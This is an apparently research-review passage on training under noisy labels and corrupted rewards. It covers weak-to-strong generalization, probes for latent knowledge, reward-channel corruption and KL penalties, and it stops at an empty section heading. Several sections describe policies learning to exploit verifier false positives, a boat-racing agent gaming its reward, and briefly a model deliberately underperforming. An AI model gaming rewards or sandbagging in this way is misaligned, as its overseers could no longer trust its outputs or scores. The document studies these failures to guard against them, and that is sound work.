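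In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edit a network after ordinary training. They estimate how sharply the loss curves, on average over many inputs, when the weights move in different directions, and they delete the directions with low average curvature. Many inputs rely on the directions with high average curvature. A direction that serves one memorized example may matter a great deal for that example but has little effect on the average.

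The team tested this on an image model trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized. The edit reduced the share of wrong labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share of mislabeled images that it classified correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, although neither training nor the edit had supplied their true labels. That is almost as high as the edited model's accuracy on new images, 71.7%. So for most of these images, the model had kept the ability to produce the right label even after memorizing the wrong one. The edit undid only part of the damage from the wrong labels, since accuracy on new images had been 67.0% before the edit and a model trained without the wrong labels reached 77.2%.

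In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the same kind of edit cut exact recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. The edited model's scores were 95–106% of the original on tests of logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on recalling facts without a source and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out the same correct steps as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall fell most for rarer kinds of facts, such as the names of companies' chief executives. An edit that targets weights with few uses can therefore remove correct knowledge along with mistakes. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that the edit completely removed the memorized passages, because further training may bring them back.

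Neither method is likely to remove a systematic error, such as labeling frogs on asphalt as trucks, though neither team tested this case. Because many training examples share the error, the network would probably learn it with the neurons that are active for every example, and in weight directions with high average curvature.

### Noise in fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which may already have learned a good deal about the task. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three kinds of noise in fine-tuning data: wrong labels or answers, typing errors in the inputs, and grammatical errors in the inputs. Each affected 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. The models were GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2, which have 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were judging whether reviews were positive, answering questions about a passage,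 and translating English into French.

Wrong labels did far more harm than typing or grammatical errors. Qwen2's accuracy on reviews fell from 94.4% to 57.7% when 40% of the labels were wrong, but stayed above 94% with either of the other errors at the same rate. Most of the internal changes were in later layers, which contain more information about the task. Early layers stayed similar to those of a model trained on clean data. Attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others, also changed little.

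Probes that read the sentiment of reviews from each layer became less accurate after training on wrong labels, whereas in the addition experiment the right answer was still easy to read. The information about sentiment may still be there, but in a form that is harder for a simple classifier to read. Even so, the result means that one can't assume a fine-tuned model keeps the right answer in an accessible form.

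Fine-tuning methods that train few weights might make a model less able to memorize mistakes. LoRA, for example, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. With 40% of the labels wrong, GPT-2 classified 75.5% of reviews correctly after training all its weights and 73.9% after LoRA, so LoRA gave no protection here. But a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that such methods were generally more robust when 20–60% of the labels were wrong.

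The GPT-2 comparison can't settle the disagreement, because chance can have a much larger effect than 1.6 percentage points. When the experimenters trained Llama-2 with 40% of the labels wrong, its accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% across three random seeds. GPT-2's accuracy also depended on which examples were mislabeled. It was 75.5% when the experimenters mislabeled especially influential examples and 82.3% when they mislabeled the same number at random.

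### Models trained to make Bob's mistakes

Systematic errors are a harder test. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For instance, they trained the models to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high, and to judge whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether it lies east of Greenwich. They built 12 such datasets and fine-tuned eight models on each, ranging in size from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

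The team trained probes to read the right answer from the activations on Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's. Each probe's score was its AUC for ranking true statements above false ones. The ceiling was the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels, and the floor was the score of one trained on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's answers. On average, the best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the team trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75% of the gap, scoring 0.79 with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

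Recovery fell further under some conditions. All the figures in this table are for probes tested on Bob's hard questions.

| Change in conditions | Probes | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the model's weights instead of using LoRA | Best type | 76% → 69% |
| Varied prompt wording instead of one template (one model, Mistral 7B) | Average of all types | 63% → 41% |
| Fitting a probe without labels on all questions instead of only Alice's easy ones | Contrast-consistent search | 54% → 15% |

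Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the activations that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, so it needs almost no labels. Its poor result on the full set of questions is discouraging, because such methods were meant for questions that people can't label. Probes in the middle layers usually matched the truth, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong output.

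The setup also made the right answer easier to find than it might be after training on real ratings. Fine-tuning taught the models the correct answers on Alice's prompts, and the name in each prompt showed which kind of answer to give. Real raters' mistakes come with no such signal. If nearly all raters make the same mistake on some kind of question, fine-tuning may never reward the right answer there, and the model would represent that answer only if it had learned it elsewhere. Mallen and colleagues suggest testing models trained on preference feedback, with prompts that don't obviously show which labels are reliable.

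A probe trained on questions people can check may also go wrong by learning to predict the rater's answer instead of the correct one. Newer methods replace the simple probe with a trained decoder or, in *Split Personality Training* (2026), with a second persona trained into the model. Researchers still need a way to tell whether these methods report the truth on questions nobody can check.

### From what a network represents to what it outputs

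A successful probe shows that a simple rule can extract the true answer from the activations, but the network may make little use of that answer. Mallen and colleagues tested this by flipping the activations along each probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers changed. The effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where probes identified the truth most accurately. Directions found by subtracting the average activations for false statements from those for true ones affected the output much more than directions found by logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier.

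Even a network that uses the true answer may give the wrong one on new inputs. Suppose two networks represent each picture with two numbers, t and a. The number t is 1 for a frog and −1 for a truck, and a is the share of the background that is asphalt. Annotators label frogs as trucks when the background is all asphalt. The first network outputs t − 3a and the second outputs t − 1.2a. A positive output means "frog".

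Both networks give the annotators' labels to frogs when the background has no asphalt or is all asphalt. But when asphalt fills half the background, the first network outputs −0.5 and labels the frog a truck, while the second outputs 0.4 and labels it a frog. A probe can read t perfectly in both networks, so only tests on new inputs can show which one training will produce.

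## Experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker one

A small model that labels training data for a larger one makes systematic errors, because it fails on questions that are too hard for it or that mislead it. The experimenters have the correct answers, so they can check whether the larger model repeats those errors on new inputs.

### OpenAI's experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the design at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the small model's labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its accuracy served as a ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

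(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The team tested them on 22 language tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and on finding the best move in chess puzzles. It also tested them on reward modeling, which means predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer. Developers use such predictions as the reward when they train chatbots.

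| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the models are close in size | Recovers less |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Recovery stays low |

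Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every setting. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained to fit its supervisor's labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, and so recover none of the performance gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. The students trained on limited data for a few epochs at most and did not become perfect imitators, which counts against describing ordinary fine-tuning as literal loss optimization. But they recovered little of the gap on reward modeling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots.

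The students' better answers probably came from pretraining. On many of the seven tasks the team examined, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. They could already do these tasks, so the weak labels mainly had to indicate which task to do.

Taking smaller steps helped in chess, where large gaps between the models caused the most trouble. The team used the small model to train a somewhat larger one, then used that one to train the next, and so on. This gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modeling.

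EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran experiments with the same design. The student models also did better than their supervisors on all but four datasets, where all the models were almost perfect.

### How much the students copied

The students often agreed with the supervisor on a larger share of inputs than the supervisor got right, so they must have copied some of its errors. But larger students agreed with those errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit when fine-tuning data is limited.

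Longer training led the student to copy more of its supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy measured against the correct labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student was apparently learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. Memorization can't easily explain the drop, because the student had not yet seen any example twice.

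Stopping training early helped, but choosing the best stopping point required correct labels. On language tasks, students recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap when training stopped where they scored best on the correct labels than when it ran to the end. Using the supervisor's labels to choose the stopping point gained only about 5 points. Those labels are a poor guide because the validation set then contains the same systematic errors as the training set. On reward modeling, even using the correct labels gained only about 5 points.

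Burns and colleagues had more success with a confidence loss, which adds a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. In a simplified version, suppose the loss gives a weight of 0.4 to the supervisor's label and 0.6 to the student's current answer, and the supervisor has wrongly labeled a question "no" while the student leans towards "yes". Ordinary cross-entropy on this example would be lowest if the student gave "yes" a probability of 0%. With the added term, the loss is lowest at 60% for as long as the student leans towards "yes", so the student can keep its answer.

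With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly by reducing how often the student repeated the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on. The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small, which makes sense because a small student's own answers are less reliable. Like early-learning regularization, the method could also entrench mistakes, in this case those the student and supervisor share.

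Another possible remedy is to filter out labels that look wrong. But weak supervisors make many of their mistakes on hard questions, so a filter can leave the student with mostly easy ones. EleutherAI instead used the trained student to improve the labels, then trained a fresh copy of the model on them. If the first student is more accurate than the supervisor, a second one that imitates the new labels exactly should do no worse than the first.

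How much a student improves on its supervisor also depends on how easily it can predict the supervisor's errors. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues replaced those errors with other kinds. Students improved more when the errors were hard to imitate than when they were easy, although the confidence loss could help even with easy ones. One commenter on LessWrong called this appendix the strongest reason to doubt that the main results are relevant, because the student overfits a lot when it can easily predict the errors. This objection is serious because item 20 is about errors that can be described briefly, and a preference for long answers may be much easier for a capable model to learn than the scattered confusions of a small one.

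### A dispute over 28 percentage points

The LessWrong commenters who disagreed about Rolnick and colleagues' MNIST results also disagreed about these. The critic of item 20 cited the finding that stronger students do better with the same supervisor. The defender replied with a rough estimate from the paper's graphs. On a language task, the supervisor was right about 60% of the time. The student agreed with it on about 90% of the questions it got right and, for a student of middling size, about 70% of those it got wrong. The student's error rate was therefore

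0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.06 + 0.28 = 0.34.

The defender attributed the 28 points to copying and concluded that copying was already the main obstacle to better performance.

Another commenter objected that this assumes the student would have answered all of those questions correctly if it had trained on correct labels. Some questions are hard for both models, and models with similar training can share quirks. When the student and the supervisor are about the same size, they make nearly the same predictions, and the student would make most of the same mistakes whatever labels it had trained on. The graphs of agreement don't include a student trained on correct labels, so they can't show which mistakes the student copied and which it would have made anyway. The two-answer format makes these harder to distinguish, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

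This objection is right, and the recovered gap allows a rough correction. The student in the estimate is right 66% of the time, 6 points more often than its supervisor. If those 6 points are half of the gap, the ceiling is 72% and the weak labels lower the student's accuracy by 6 points. If they are a quarter of the gap, the ceiling is 84% and the weak labels lower it by 18 points. Burns and colleagues describe recovering about half the gap as typical for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, and about a quarter as the median for their smallest supervisor and largest student. The weak labels therefore probably account for between 6 and 18 of the student's 34 points of error, which is well below 28 but at least as much as the student gained over its supervisor.

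Later measurements confirm that models share many mistakes even when neither has learned from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas picking among the wrong answers at random would have given a third. Some of this agreement may come from wrong options that almost any model would be likely to choose.

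A fourth commenter considered what happens as students get stronger while the supervisor stays the same. They thought careful early stopping could usually prevent performance from declining, provided that people rate the steps of the model's work and not just its results, and that the model isn't deliberately doing badly. Developers could choose the stopping point using trends from smaller models and from similar tasks for which they have good labels. But stronger students might have to stop training so early that their performance levels off. The commenter added that performance could still decline, depending on whether the ability to predict the supervisor's errors grows faster with scale than the ability to do the task.

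A plateau would be much less dangerous than the outcome Yudkowsky describes. It would still mean that training on weak labels doesn't bring out everything the model can do, and the developers might not know how much is missing.

### Theories of how a student can beat its teacher

A student can also improve on its labels without pretraining. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes a student that starts with no knowledge of the task. The teacher and student each have a first layer of fixed random weights, and training changes only their output weights. The teacher fits the true target as well as its limited number of neurons allows. The student, which has unlimited neurons, then trains on the teacher's outputs.

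One can split the teacher's output into patterns of different complexity. After training for a time t, the student has learned a share

1 − e^(−ψt)

of each pattern, where ψ is larger for patterns that the network learns faster. If the target consists of fast patterns and most of the teacher's errors lie in slow ones, there is a period in which the student has learned the target but few of the errors.

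Suppose the target is a single pattern of size 1. The teacher outputs 0.9 times this pattern plus an unrelated error with an average square of 0.09, so its mean squared error is 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.10. Let ψ be 1 for the target and 0.01 for the unrelated error. At t = 5, the student has learned over 99% of the teacher's version of the target but only 5% of the unrelated error, and its mean squared error is about 0.011. By t = 500, it has learned over 99% of both, and its mean squared error has risen to 0.099.

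The student learns only a share of what the teacher's output contains, so it can't recover the missing tenth of the target, and its error can't fall below 0.01, the square of the teacher's error. Oliveira and Paquette derive this limit for any target. They also show that stopping training at the right time brings the student's error within a constant factor of the limit when all parts of the target are equally complex. When the target mixes simple and complex parts, the parts may need different stopping times, and the student can gain less. If the teacher is too small to learn the target at all, the student gains essentially nothing. The results for these networks rely on an approximation that simulations support but that Oliveira and Paquette haven't fully proved.

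A pretrained student can do better than this, since it may have learned things that its teacher hasn't. But early stopping won't help any student that learns the teacher's errors as fast as it learns the target, as in the earlier example of frogs on asphalt.

Other proofs rely on the student being unable to fit the teacher's errors. Suppose the student can represent only a limited set of functions, which includes the truth and every weighted average of its members. If the student picks the function in this set closest to the teacher's labels, its squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the squared distance between that function and the labels. Charikar and colleagues (2024), whose work Oliveira and Paquette discuss, measure the student's improvement through this kind of disagreement. A student flexible enough to represent the teacher's errors, and with enough data to learn them,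 would therefore lose the advantage.

Shin and colleagues (2025) relate the student's gain over its supervisor to how often inputs contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. A supervisor that recognizes only the easy pattern can label such inputs correctly, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a simplified classification problem in which the student can go from random guessing to perfect generalization. Oh and colleagues (2025) analyze convolutional networks, which learn their own features, and find that early stopping helps the student when data is plentiful. These proofs show that a student can surpass its teacher for several reasons, but none predicts how a large language model will respond to a particular human bias.

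### Models that make similar mistakes

If a student improves by drawing on knowledge that its supervisor lacks, it should gain more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. They measured similarity by

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

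where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach by chance. The measure is 0 for independent models and higher for models that make the same mistakes. For example, if two models are right on 60% and 80% of two-answer questions, they should agree on 56% by chance. If they actually agree on 78%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer.

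Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. This is a correlation, since the team didn't vary similarity while holding everything else fixed, but it fits the idea that the gain comes from combining different knowledge. Because the supervisor can have knowledge that the student lacks, Goel and colleagues argue that the usual ceiling, the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, underestimates what training on a weaker model's labels could achieve.

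They also found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models, reports that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. A developer who replaces human evaluators with a strong model may therefore get more accurate labels but also more mistakes that the student already shares.

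Such mistakes are hard to notice because model evaluators also give better scores to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues describe a large Qwen model that judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of such questions, where the team could check the answers, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. The link between similarity and scores remained for all nine judges after the team controlled for accuracy.

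### How far a weak model stands in for a person

Burns and colleagues name two reasons their results probably look better than results from training on human labels would. First, GPT-4 had little reason to learn what mistakes much smaller models make, whereas a model pretrained on human writing learns a lot about how people think and what they get wrong. Such a model may therefore find it easier to predict a human evaluator than a small model. Christiano had the same worry about models that can reuse their machinery for predicting people. Second, the pretraining data contained many examples of people doing tasks like these well, so a model's knowledge may be harder to bring out on questions that no person can answer.

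Another difference works in the opposite direction. A supervisor that gets 60% of two-answer questions right is only slightly better than a coin flip, and people do much better than that on many of the questions developers ask them. But even a fairly accurate person can have a consistent bias that a student model learns easily.

In the reward modeling task, the "correct" labels are themselves human preferences, so a student that learned every bias in those preferences would get a perfect score. The experiment can therefore show how much a small model's errors distort a larger model's predictions of what people prefer, but not whether the larger model would avoid repeating people's own errors.

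One reader of the paper suggested that poor recovery on this task could seem like good news, because a very capable model trained on people's preferences might reproduce them as they are instead of substituting supposedly more correct ones. That would be reassuring where the preferences themselves matter, as with the tone of a letter. But when people judge whether a program is safe to run, their answers are only evidence about the program, and a model that reproduces those answers will also approve the unsafe programs that people miss.

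## How a corrupted reward differs from a wrong label

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own responses, whereas the networks in the experiments so far trained on inputs that someone else chose. The model, called the policy, produces a response, an evaluator gives it a reward, and the training procedure makes rewarded responses more likely. The changed policy then produces the next batch. When language models train on mathematics or coding problems, the evaluator is often a verifier, which is a program or another model that gives a reward of 1 to the responses it accepts and 0 to the rest. A common method samples several responses to one problem and raises the probability of those whose reward is above the group's average.

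### The policy supplies its own training examples

If 1% of the labels in a fixed dataset are wrong, a network that learns every error as a rule is wrong on about 1% of similar inputs. But a policy can move towards the responses that wrongly earn rewards until it produces little else.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, describe this with a simple example. The starting policy gives a good response 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, and a judge mistakenly scores the bad response one point higher. They assume that training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr), where r is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The result is the best policy when developers penalize drift from the starting model, and a weaker penalty means a larger β.

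The odds of a bad response start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of e^β. At β = 5 the policy gives a bad response 60% of the time, and at β = 10 it does so 99.6% of the time. Yet someone who checked the judge on the starting model's responses would have found it correct on about 99% of them.

### Random errors slow learning down

A false positive is a reward for a wrong response, and a false negative is a missing reward for a right one. Suppose first that both errors are random. Let a be the false-positive rate, b the false-negative rate, and r the true reward, which is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong response then earns a reward with probability a, and a right one with probability 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

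expected observed reward = a + J r, where J = 1 − a − b.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, wrong responses earn 0.2 on average and right ones 0.7, so J, the difference, is 0.5. The 0.2 that both share on average disappears when training subtracts the group's average reward. The remaining signal is half as strong as with a perfect verifier, but it still favors right responses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that many methods also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which scales the signal by another factor.

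*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the outcome of such training depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, the share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. Random errors that leave J positive therefore change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as with a perfect verifier. By their equations, that is about right for reducing wrong responses from 50% to 25% in the example, but reducing them to 1% takes about five times as many steps. With a perfect verifier, the rewards in a group hardly vary once the policy is nearly always right, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences. Random errors keep the rewards varying, which removes most of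 that magnification.

The prediction assumes that the error rates don't depend on the response, that the policy sometimes gives right responses to begin with, and that there is no penalty for drift. With a penalty, training settles on a mixture of right and wrong responses, and a smaller J leaves more wrong ones.

Random errors can be less harmful in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. Suppose a verifier rejects every wrong response but also 70% of the right ones. A classifier that learned the most common verdict would call every response wrong, but a policy trained on the same verdicts would still improve, because only right responses ever earn a reward. J, the acceptance rate for right responses minus the rate for wrong ones, is 0.3.

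### When the error depends on the response

J is no longer fixed when some wrong responses are more likely to earn a reward than others. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right responses and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but accepts every wrong response that contains a certain phrase. The starting policy is right half the time and uses the phrase in 1% of its responses, all of them wrong. The table applies the earlier multiplication rule, using the average reward for each kind of response as its score, and recalculates J for the updated policy's responses.

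| β | Right | Ordinary wrong | Wrong with the phrase | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 92% | 3% | 5% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 48% | under 1% | 52% | −0.20 |
| 40 | 2% | under 1% | 98% | −0.20 |

At first the policy improves, because most of its wrong responses are ordinary ones that rarely earn any reward. But responses with the phrase earn more than right responses do, so they eventually dominate. Measuring J before training would not reveal this problem, because the verifier would score fairly well. The average observed reward would not reveal it either, since it rises from 0.46 at the start to 0.79 at β = 5 and almost 1 at β = 40.

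Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A verifier that wrongly rewards a certain phrase does no harm if the policy never uses that phrase. They also note that nobody has yet extended Rad and colleagues' theory to exploitable errors.

### A formal model of corrupted rewards

An older and more general theory does not assume that errors are random. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that takes actions to move between a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function that can vary by state turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing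 every race. The observed reward in the lagoon is high, but the true reward is zero.

They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. They first show that no agent can do well if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible. Any world can be paired with a second one in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and the corruption exactly hides the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and the more true reward it collects in one, the less it collects in the other. The same problem arose with labels, where raters who choose the longer answer 65% of the time could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

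In their second result, Everitt and colleagues assume that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that states with high true rewards are common. Even then, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, two corrupt ones are enough to make the agent lose 99% of the reward it could have had. By comparison, a classifier would lose about 2% of its accuracy if two of 100 equally common kinds of input had wrong labels.

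An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do just as badly. After visiting every state, it stays in the one that looks best. If that state's reward is corrupt, the agent never finds out, because it can observe a state's reward only while in that state.

These are worst cases. If the corrupt states were scattered at random, the agent would seldom pick one. But in the boat race and similar examples, the agent goes to the corrupt states because their rewards are inflated.

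### Choosing at random among high rewards

One remedy is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward.

Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt. The best threshold in the theorem by Everitt and colleagues is about 0.968, and their assumption about high rewards guarantees about 32 states above it. At worst, one of these is the corrupt state, with a true reward of zero. The agent avoids it with probability of about 0.968 and then gets a true reward of at least 0.968, so its average true reward is at least 0.968², or about 0.94. Its regret is at most about 0.06, while an agent that maximizes observed reward could have a regret close to 1.

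Choosing at random thus restores some of supervised learning's tolerance for rare errors. But it depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones among those with the highest observed reward. In a small grid world with one corrupt square, an ordinary learning algorithm ended up with an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. Quantilizing agents got true rewards of 0.05 to 0.38 when the grid had one good square and 0.67 to 0.77 when it had four.

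The agent also has to randomize over states rather than actions. Suppose 99 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state with almost the same observed reward. Picking an action at random leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, while picking a state at random does so only half the time. Language models could have this problem because they can word the same trick in thousands of ways. A policy that sampled at random from high-scoring responses might mostly produce versions of one trick.

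### Learning about a state from elsewhere

The other remedy gives the agent information about states it isn't in, for example from a person who evaluates them separately. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. In their example, two states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt.

Suppose an agent visits two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state. If it observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first one is. With decoupled feedback, the agent gets a report on both states from each state. If both reports give 0 and 1, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both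 states to be corrupt.

More generally, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt. In the second case, most of the reports must be right. The agent's average regret then falls to zero with enough time.

The supervised counterparts are a small set of trusted labels and a vote among several annotators. Decoupled feedback, like voting, can't correct an error that all the reports share. It assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report, as with a broken sensor, rather than on what the report is about. But a person who overrates persuasive wrong answers will do so wherever the agent is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption suits sensor faults better than human misjudgments.

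Trusted labels also have to cover the right responses. With a fixed dataset, a random sample shows how often evaluators make each mistake in that data. In reinforcement learning, a random sample of the starting model's responses can miss the mistakes that training will amplify. Suppose the bad responses in the first example, which are 1% of the total, are split evenly among 1,000 tricks, and each expert label corrects the judge on only one response. A given trick then appears in about one of every 100,000 responses.

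Dandapanthula and colleagues instead choose responses that a policy trained against the uncorrected judge might give, with extra weight on the rarer ones. In their simple model, about 20,000 labels are then enough to find all 1,000 tricks with 95% probability. Their method for choosing the responses assumes the judge's errors are not too large, which developers usually can't verify.

Developers can also correct rewards for known error rates, as they can correct a loss. But these corrections again assume that these rates depend only on whether the response is right, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of the corrections against a false positive that a model can exploit.

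### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. This lowers the reward when the policy moves far from responses on which the evaluator was reasonably accurate.

The closest supervised counterpart to the penalty is early stopping. In the example with the phrase, a fairly strong penalty (β = 5) leaves the policy right 92% of the time, while a weak one (β = 40) leaves it right 2% of the time. A good setting exists, but one can't find it from the observed rewards, just as one can't tell when to stop training from a validation set that contains the annotators' errors.

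Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a case in which even a very small KL divergence gives no protection. They split the observed reward into the response's true value and an error. If the observed reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

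Suppose the starting model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses gains at least 10 points on average, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.15. A policy that scores above 100,000 in 0.01% of its responses also gains at least 10 points on average, but its divergence is about 0.0024. If the tail were light, with probability e^(−t) of scoring above t, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

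Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model, so it is hardly any better unless true value has a heavy tail of its own. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. If developers subtract a fixed multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, Kwa and colleagues think the policy is more likely to move far from the starting model.

If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the policy's true value grow without limit. This result depends heavily on independence. Suppose the judge is exact on very good and very bad responses but makes large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses. This is a systematic error, and it can occur even when the errors are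 light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available reward models, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. For one of the models, they searched for text with an unusually high reward. If a policy produced the highest-reward text from this search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out more extreme ones. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 avoids heavy tails, but a policy can still exploit it, as the example with the phrase shows.

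Later work changes either the penalty or the reward. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. In the 1/t³ example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 for the first policy and 16.1 for the second, so the more extreme policy now gets the larger penalty. For a family of heavy tails somewhat thinner than 1/t³, they prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in observed reward. The proof doesn't guarantee that the policy's true value improves.

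The same paper considers best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and a judge picks the highest-scoring one. This makes any given response at most n times as likely, so with n = 16, a trick that appears in one response in a billion would be picked less than 16 times in a billion. Very rare errors therefore stay rare, but errors that already appear in one response in 20 can become common.

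*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. It reports that a policy trained on this model needed no KL penalty, whereas one trained on the original model did much worse without it. The supervised counterpart is a noise-robust loss, which also changes the training signal instead of limiting how far training goes. A pessimistic reward model works only if it gives low enough scores to the responses that the original scored too high, including responses nobody has seen yet.

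## Experiments on reinforcement learning with faulty verifiers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier supplies the rewards for a language model's answers, so people don't have to rate them. For math problems, the verifier compares the model's final answer, which goes in a marked place, with an answer key. For programming problems, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.

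But verifiers make mistakes too, and answer keys contain them. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that programs that compare mathematical answers are almost always right when they accept an answer, but reject 7–14% of right answers on average, often because of unexpected notation. Code tests more often accept wrong programs. Language models used as verifiers also tend to accept too much. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

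### Random and systematic errors in an arithmetic task

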